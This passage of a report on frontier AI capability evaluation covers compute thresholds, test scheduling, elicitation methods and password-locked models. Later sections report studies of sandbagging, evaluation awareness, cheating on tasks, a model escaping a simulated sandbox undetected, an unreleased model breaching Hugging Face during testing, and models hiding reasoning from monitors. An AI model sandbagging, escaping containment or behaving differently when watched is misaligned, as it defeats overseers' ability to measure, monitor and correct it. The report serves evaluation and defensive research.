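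If developers add the small model's compute to the total, as the Commission asks, they cannot hide a large run by splitting it in two. But expansion can still reduce the total compute needed. If it halves that compute, developers can use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to make a model as good as one trained from scratch with 1.6 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the EU's threshold for expanded models from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

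The evidence for such specific numbers is weak. The 76% saving comes from a small image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. Savings of this size may not carry over to models thousands of times larger. Expansion is also like any other improvement in training methods, in that a raw count of operations doesn't reflect it but effective compute is meant to.

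Distillation probably matters more, because leading developers use it routinely. According to Epoch AI, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten. They base this partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which is not the same as a saving in training compute. They describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below it.

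Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either dividing the threshold by ten for such students or applying the rules to any student whose teacher was over the threshold. The second option seems better because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of the saving, but it requires developers to disclose teachers they have kept private. They would also adjust the count for models that use unusually large amounts of compute when answering.

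Casper and colleagues recommend pairing a compute threshold with a separate one for cost. A developer that pays people to write training data uses a lot of money and almost no compute, while one that generates the data by machine does the reverse. Having both thresholds makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by substituting one resource for the other.

### Adding up different kinds of training

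Even a complete count adds together operations that have very different effects, as Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. They estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

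Some of that gain came from letting o1-high reason at greater length before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a more direct measure because the scores come from one model over the course of reinforcement learning. That training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

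Suppose one model gets 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and nothing else, while another gets 8 × 10^24 of pretraining and 1.6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The second model's total is lower, at 9.6 × 10^24, and falls below the EU's threshold, but it would very probably be better at mathematics.

A regulator might try to correct for this by giving reinforcement learning extra weight in the sum, but the right weight is unclear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that a model can learn about three bits of information from each token late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it learns at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens or, for long agent tasks, more than a million. By this measure, reinforcement learning can be around a million times less efficient than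 pretraining.

The two findings are compatible if reinforcement learning builds great skill in the areas a developer chooses to train, while pretraining improves a model in general. The Oxford essay offers this as a hypothesis, and its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it learns. If the hypothesis is right, the proper weight for reinforcement learning depends on the ability. It would be high for hacking if the developer trained the model on hacking exercises, and perhaps close to zero for a subject that training didn't cover.

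The problem grows with the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and few developers publish that share. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pretraining. At that pace, a developer that started with reasoning training at 10% of its pretraining compute would use about as much compute for each within half a year. In July 2025, xAI said the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 was at the scale of pretraining, but it didn't give a figure in FLOP.

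Separate compute figures for each training stage are more useful to evaluators than a total. If a small model and a large one differ in the share of compute used for reinforcement learning as well as in overall compute, either difference could explain a gap between their scores. With the separate figures, evaluators can look for models that differ in only one stage.

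## Choosing which models to test, and when

Evaluators can test small trial models, checkpoints from the main training run, the base model, the model after post-training, or the finished product. Testing early leaves the developer more room to change its plans, but a model tested later is closer to what people will use. A safety policy also needs a rule for when the next test is due.

### From small trial models to the finished product

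Before a developer commits to a large training run, it can only test smaller models. If it trains them by the same recipe, with the same kinds of data and the same share of reinforcement learning, their scores form a trend that evaluators can extend to the large model. Training four models with 1/1,000, 1/300, 1/100 and 1/30 of the main run's compute adds only about 5% to the total. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that summer while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. But a small model may fail every attempt at a task the large one can do, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding.

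Checkpoints come from the large model itself, so testing them can reveal abilities that didn't appear in the small models. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually understates what the finished model can do, partly because it has seen less data. Developers also typically make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle and often makes the loss fall faster than the earlier trend suggested. Many developers save their best data for this stage too. Finally, a mid-run checkpoint has had no post-training, so it may fail a test simply because it doesn't follow the instructions.

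Task scores can also lag behind loss (Hillebrandt, 2023, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*). Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A checkpoint that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts, while a finished model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 36%. Giving credit for each completed step would show progress sooner, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring such scoring. Evaluators can also give a copy of the checkpoint some quick post-training before they test it, though this will not match months of reinforcement learning.

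Testing the finished base model avoids the problems that come from stopping pretraining early. It is also useful because developers often build several products from one base model, and because anyone who stole it could fine-tune it for any purpose. But its scores leave out what post-training will add, which can be most of the gain in skills such as hacking.

The best evidence of capability comes from the model after post-training, preferably in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The product adds filters, tools and limits on use. Testing the product shows whether its safeguards work, but a low score may be due to the filters and reveal little about the underlying model. Developers need both results, and need to repeat the tests if they change the model before release. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on the network simulation,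 though with ten attempts each the gap could be chance.

### Testing at every fourfold rise in compute

For several years, Anthropic based its testing schedule partly on scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rule from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment of each model. It then ran a comprehensive one if the model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of advances in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic counted those advances in months because it had no precise way to measure them.

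The rule compared each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, not with the previous release. Otherwise, a developer could avoid full tests indefinitely by improving its models in small steps. If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step comes near a factor of four, but the fourth release has about 5.1 times (1.5^4) the effective compute of the last fully tested model.

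In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The South Korean company Naver similarly aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and uses compute as one indicator of performance.

### A schedule for one training run

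In an invented example, the last model that a company fully tested took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The next run will take 8 × 10^26, with methods three times as efficient, so each operation counts for three of the old ones. The first fourfold step in effective compute comes when the new run has used:

4 × (5 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The next step comes at four times that amount, about 2.7 × 10^26. The run ends before the following step, at 1.07 × 10^27, so the company finishes with a test of the completed model. The table assumes that the run lasts 100 days at a steady pace.

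| Compute used so far (FLOP) | Day | Effective compute, as a multiple of the last tested model's | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 6.7 × 10^25 | 8 | 4 | first test |
| 2 × 10^26 | 25 | 12 | first test if the company counts only raw compute |
| 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 | 16 | second test |
| 8 × 10^26 | 100 | 48 | final test |

If the company ignored the better methods, it would think the finished model had 16 times the compute of the old one, not the equivalent of 48 times, and would wait until day 25 for its first test. Suppose that a dangerous ability appears at nine times the old model's effective compute, which the run reaches on day 19, and an easier precursor appears at three times, which it reaches on day 6. A test of the day 8 checkpoint can find the precursor eleven days before the dangerous ability appears, while a first test on day 25 would find both at once.

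The factor of three is an estimate. If the true gain is fivefold, the new model already has 6.7 times the old one's effective compute at the first test.

Testing at each fourfold increase in compute also works badly for post-training. If the company uses another 10% of the run's compute on reinforcement learning, the increase is too small to trigger a test, although the gain in ability can be far larger. Two months of reinforcement learning could also start and finish between tests held six months apart. Requiring a test at the end of post-training would catch the change.

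### What company frameworks and the EU Code require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses and has no fourfold rule in its timing requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, with evidence from capability evaluations. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis.

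OpenAI's framework ties assessments to deployment. Version 2, as METR quotes it, requires OpenAI to assess every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. A major change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new assessment. So can an update or a distilled model that turns out to be much more capable than expected. If OpenAI forecasts a possible severe risk during development, it also chooses a checkpoint to assess. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

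Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google DeepMind checks for these changes by running automated benchmarks and other capability tests, for example when a pretraining or post-training run ends.

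The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, combines frequent light tests with occasional full ones. Signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points based on things like time, training compute, stage of development or inference compute. The rule on these lighter tests doesn't specify what multiple of training compute should trigger one. If the results are worrying, signatories test more broadly or in more depth. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

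Rules based on capability or stage of development handle sudden gains from post-training better than a rule based on a fourfold increase in compute. But they rely more on the company's judgement of what counts as "significantly more capable", whereas an auditor could check a compute multiple against the records of a training run. Microsoft's framework leaves less to judgement because Microsoft screens models during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and again at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

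### Testing before internal use

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, for example to write code and run experiments. A test just before public release may therefore come weeks or months after some risks have begun. The Forum distinguishes risks by how early they arise. Misuse by people with few resources mostly becomes a concern once a model is widely available, so tests for it can wait until closer to release. A model that can act on its own or deceive its testers may be dangerous inside the company, and one that would help a hostile state may be dangerous as soon as someone can steal the weights.

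Companies' external safety tests have not all been timed the same way relative to internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one answer was that external safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. Another was that external tests of cyber-offence, scheming and awareness of being tested all came before it. Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected failures during limited internal use that led the company to pause access.

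A model can do damage while it is still being tested. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company decides how closely to watch a model based on how capable it seems, it needs some measure of the model's hacking ability before giving it tools, including the tools used in larger tests.

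The frameworks only partly address this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans, but this works only if OpenAI tests for that level early enough. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The model may be in use throughout that time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. The company now waits 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research, one of the voluntary measures in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

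California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, would require a decision even earlier. Before scaling up its leading model, a company would have to use test results and scaling laws to argue that the next round of training won't produce a hazardous ability for which it lacks safeguards. A third party would have to approve the argument. This protects against internal risks from the first day the new model exists, but it depends on the forecast being right, so the company would still need to test the model during training.

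### The cost of frequent tests, and cheap screening

Full assessments, which can take two weeks, are too slow to repeat every few days. In the example above, an assessment of the day 8 checkpoint would finish on day 22, three days after the dangerous ability appeared. Evaluators can test a copy while training continues, but by day 22 the run will have used 2.7 times as much compute as the model they tested. Pausing the run for two weeks would solve this but leave about $112 million worth of computing time idle. That figure uses MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, which puts the run's cost at $800 million, or $8 million a day.

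A cheaper approach is to screen models with automated tests and save full assessments for those that stand out. Evaluators can track benchmark scores, or perplexity on scientific and technical text, throughout a training run. If a one-day screen found the precursor on day 9, the company would still have ten days to act. Hillebrandt suggests checking more often as a run approaches the level of the last frontier model, and stopping the run automatically if the scores jump. The proposal also included a limit of 10^26 FLOP on any run, which developers have since exceeded.

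Some developers skip frontier assessments for general-purpose models below a set amount of compute. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, instead compares its model with an outside model that is definitely below a capability threshold. If its own model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too. The presumption is reasonable for models of a similar kind, but a model with unusual training data could score lower overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

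Even a good screen will miss some dangerous models if it has to check many. Suppose a company screens 40 models a year, four of them have a dangerous ability, and the screen has a 90% chance of catching each of the four. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A lower cutoff that catches each one 98% of the time reduces that chance to 8%. If the lower cutoff sends 12 models to full assessment instead of six, at two weeks each, full assessments take 24 weeks a year instead of 12. That is still far less than the 80 weeks it would take to assess all 40.

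The Forum warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how a rise in a benchmark score will translate into real-world ability. Still, a score that departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models is a good reason to look more closely. This includes unexpectedly low scores, which may mean that the test was set up badly or that the model underperformed on purpose.

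## Getting a model to show all it can do

A test score depends on both the model and the prompts, tools and time that evaluators give it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they record and the best score that anyone with a given budget could get from the same model. This gap can be very large. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with better supporting software. Evaluators can't measure the gap directly, because they would need to know the best possible method. They can keep trying to narrow it and check their methods on models whose hidden abilities they already know.

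### From refusals to repeated attempts

Evaluators first need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so developers often keep one that has had most of its post-training but no refusal training. Evaluators also need the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run hacking evaluations without the safeguards that released models have.

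Some refusals usually remain, and how evaluators count them can change the result. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals as failures would have cut the 45% to roughly 16% and removed most of the increase over earlier models. Evaluators should report the share of refusals alongside the score.

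The next step is to write good prompts, which can explain the task fully, show a few solved examples, or ask the model to plan before it acts. Small changes in wording can matter. In one study, some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking each question in several ways. However, a prompt can give too much help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French dictionary supplies the ability that the test is meant to measure.

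Evaluators should choose prompts on practice tasks and keep the real test for the end. Suppose they try 20 prompts on a test of 100 questions, and the model's true score with each is 40%. If the 20 results vary independently, the best will be about 49% on average, purely by luck.

The next step is to give the model tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the specialist software that a human expert would use. Evaluators need to check that the tools work and that the task is possible. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking exercise so that no model could solve it, and a score of zero would not have measured the model's ability. UK AISI noticed the error because the model's persistent attempts to cheat triggered a security alert. Cheating can also make a score too high, so evaluators need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to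 look for cheating, and treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound.

Fine-tuning goes further than prompting. Evaluators train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test, using either good worked solutions or rewards for success, and they keep the test tasks out of the training data. A little fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model can already do, while a lot can teach it new skills. This difference matters less if evaluators are concerned about someone who has the model's weights, since that person can do both.

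Evaluators also allow several attempts. A model that solves each task in 8% of attempts will solve about 57% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.92^10). If it always solves 8% of the tasks and never solves the others, its score after ten attempts is still 8%. Counting any success in ten is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt worked. If the attacker could not tell, evaluators should make the model settle on one answer, for example by majority vote. The number of tokens allowed per attempt is a separate choice that also has large effects.

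Finally, evaluators record what they did. METR (2026) states that, for its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it had ten business days of access, could see the model's written reasoning, and ran a few tasks, which it names. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Readers can tell from this that METR's own testing was brief.

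A fuller record would give staff hours, fine-tuning data and compute, and the score after each improvement. In an invented example, a model's score rises from 12% to 20% once it stops refusing, to 27% with better prompts, to 41% with tools and to 48% after fine-tuning. Each step added at least seven points, so another might too. If three more weeks of work had added nothing, the gap between the measured score and the best the model can do would probably be smaller, though someone might still find a method the evaluators hadn't thought of.

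### Equal effort for every model

When evaluators compare models of different sizes, any difference in the effort they put into testing each one shows up as a difference between the models. The invented scores below are for three models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before. With full effort on every model, each tenfold increase adds 15 points. The last row extends each trend by one more tenfold increase in compute.

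| Training compute | Full effort on every model | Less effort on smaller models | Less effort on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Forecast for 10^27 FLOP | 85% | 95% | 70% |

Evaluators can get the third column if they test each model at its release and their software improves over the years. They can get the fourth if they had months with the small models but only two weeks with the largest before its launch. The second mistake is more dangerous because it makes the next model look weaker than it will be. A company that requires stronger safeguards at 80% would then start training that model without preparing them.

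Evaluators can avoid much of this by retesting older models with the current software. Switching between two versions of Anthropic's software reversed the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on a virology test. If an older model is no longer available, evaluators can run the new model with the old software for the comparison, and test the new model separately with the best methods they have.

Giving each model the same tools, number of attempts and staff hours for adapting prompts is fairer than always using identical prompts. A prompt that someone spent a month refining on one model may work badly on another. Larger models may still gain more from the same effort. For example, asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, and some techniques do nothing until a model is large enough. Performance then rises more steeply with model size, and forecasts should include this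 effect because it reflects a real difference between the models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points on a biology test and five points on a programming test can represent very different amounts of progress. To put such improvements on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and it would take compute C′ to reach that score without it, then:

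CEG = C′ / C

Suppose that models without tools score 30% at 10^24 FLOP and 45% at 10^25, so that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. With tools, the smaller model scores 40.5%. That is 10.5 points more, or 0.7 of the way to the larger model's score, so:

C′ = 10^24 × 10^0.7 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

The CEG is therefore about 5. On this test, the small model with tools performs like a model trained with five times as much compute.

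Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running experiments, and looked for cases in which a model with some technique beat a larger model without it. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. On a different set of questions it beat only a model with seven times its compute. The table gives some of their other estimates.

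| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of original compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
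| Software that lets a model plan, act and learn from mistakes | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |

The gains apply to particular tests, whereas extra pretraining tends to improve a model at most things. Training a model to follow instructions had a CEG above 3,900 for that task but made no difference on many language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and it is unclear how well the gains combine. Two techniques with a CEG of 5 each will have a combined CEG of less than 25 if they fix the same mistakes.

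The estimates also come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Current reasoning models already write out their steps, so asking them to do so probably adds much less than it did then. The training that led them to do this has brought large gains for little compute, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1-high suggested.

This matters to evaluators mainly because a model can improve a lot after its last test, and many people can afford to improve it. In the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, or under $100,000 at MIRI's price for compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

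### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Evaluators who raise a model's score can't tell how much ability they have still missed. To address this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure a password-locked model's full ability by using the password, then see how much of it various methods recovered without the password.

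The models had about seven billion parameters, and the main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from. Explanations of mistakes improved quickly but stayed well below the level that the password unlocked.

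Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked worked poorly, though. This suggests that evaluators may miss a hidden dangerous skill if they look for it by fine-tuning the model on harmless tasks.

The quality of the examples mattered too. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than the weaker one but often far below their own full ability, however many examples they saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result makes such a test less conclusive. The problem would be worse for an ability that exceeds any human expert's, because nobody could write good examples.

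Evaluators who can't produce good answers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise them. In one version of the experiment, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it produced hardly any correct solutions to reward. Hidden abilities may be even harder to recover in real models, because training can't reinforce an ability that a model never shows.

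These locks may be unusually easy to remove, because the researchers added most of them by fine-tuning finished models. In a small-scale experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built models with a more robust lock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a fixed change to the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. For programming, only fine-tuning worked.

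More recent attempts to change the internal activity have succeeded. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) identified a single direction in that activity that acts like a switch. Performance stayed low until they moved the model along this direction almost to the level of an honest reference, and then it recovered. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method closed between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A direction found using school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge.

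This could let evaluators look for the switch without expert answers on dangerous topics. But the direction differed depending on whether the models underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A method that works on deliberately locked models might therefore miss an ability that is hidden for some other reason. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) instead disables the internal components whose connections change most when a model underperforms. This recovered suppressed ability, left honest performance almost intact, and made existing methods work better.

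### Fine-tuning for the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its refusals and train it for a harmful purpose, and the developer can't take the model back. Testing only the released version therefore isn't enough. The developer can train a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as a well-equipped attacker would, and test that copy.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it used reinforcement learning to train one copy on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. It trained another to work alone on hacking exercises with programming tools. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology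 but would not advance the frontier by much. The results contributed to its decision to release the models.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would be, since OpenAI probably had more skill and better training software than most attackers. It still isn't a strict upper bound, because someone could use better data or more compute, or apply methods that appeared after 2025 to the same weights. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that o3 was safe enough, even though o3 already beat most virology experts at troubleshooting.

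The same approach could show how much damage a thief could do with a closed model's weights. It could also make comparisons between models of different scales fairer, as long as the developer trains each one with similar care. The drawback is that the developer deliberately creates a dangerous model and has to protect or delete it.

### Can testers tell when a model is holding back?

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers train password-locked models to sandbag, but a model might also do so because it learned during training that a high score on a dangerous skill leads to outcomes it is trying to avoid. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise at UK AISI, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging.

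A red team of three or four people prepared five models from one open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Two sandbagged on some tests, scoring at least ten percentage points below what they could reach. The other three performed honestly. The red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the testers. A blue team of similar size then tried to identify the sandbaggers. It also had a weaker model for comparison, which it knew to be honest.

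In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers, largely because their odd habits looked suspicious. Internal measurements indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but the odd habits caused false alarms in these measurements too.

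In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 examples. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than expected by chance. The training had sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

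Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 72% after it sees one correct answer. The evaluators may not know whether it had been holding back or hadn't understood the format. Either way, it can score 72%, and they should compare that figure with the pass mark. The reason for the rise matters more for deciding whether to trust the model than for measuring what it can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples from the test to remove any sandbagging.

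Training on examples from other tests, on which the models were not sandbagging, did not restore the hidden performance. Neither did training the models to stop refusing, so a version without refusals can still underperform. The exercise used tests with clear right answers, and the results may not carry over to open-ended work such as planning an experiment. The final game included only two sandbaggers, both trained directly to underperform, so the exercise can't show how often the remedy would work on a model that had developed the behaviour by itself.

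As of December 2025, models could sandbag when prompted to, but UK AISI had no evidence of them trying it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK AISI report. Models have become much more capable since then.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

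A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 had a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity connected the awareness to a particular choice the model made. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic says little about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much.

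A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. On a task that tempts models to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

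A model's awareness that it is being tested is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, which measure what a model chooses to do. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Capability tests measure the best a model can do. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't help a model break into a network or design a working protein, so a genuine success is still good evidence. Awareness could even raise a score closer to the model's true ability, since much of its training rewards doing well on test-like tasks.

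A failure is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a success, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities and tries less hard will score too low. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 could often tell when it was in a certain kind of test, but not that any capability score was too low.

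To show that, evaluators could give a model the same harmless questions with and without a label that calls them a test of dangerous abilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design with a model that has instructions to underperform on such tests. The questions stay the same, so a lower score with the label would suggest that the model was holding back. Suppose that a model gets 70% of 500 questions right without the label and 60% of another 500, equally hard, with it. The standard error of the difference is:

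√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 3 percentage points

A gap of ten points is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and the same gap could easily be noise. Evaluators would also need to check that refusals don't explain the gap, and to try a neutral label of similar length in case any extra text distracts the model.

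Other patterns would add to the evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming. It might do much worse on dangerous topics than on harmless ones that need the same knowledge, while similar models show no such gap. It might solve hard problems but fail easy ones. It might also score well below chance. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 correct answers, so a model that gets only 12 probably knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them. A sudden jump in score after training on one example would be further evidence, although the honest models in UK AISI's exercise show that such a jump can have an innocent cause.

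Evaluators should check a model's written reasoning for plans to underperform, which would be the most direct evidence that it is holding back. Finding none is becoming less reassuring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Deciding to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly takes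 far less reasoning than that, so a model could probably do it without writing anything down.

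## Testing with different amounts of inference compute

A model that fails a task with a budget of one million tokens may solve it with ten million. Evaluators therefore learn more from plotting the share of tasks solved against the token budget per task than from a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

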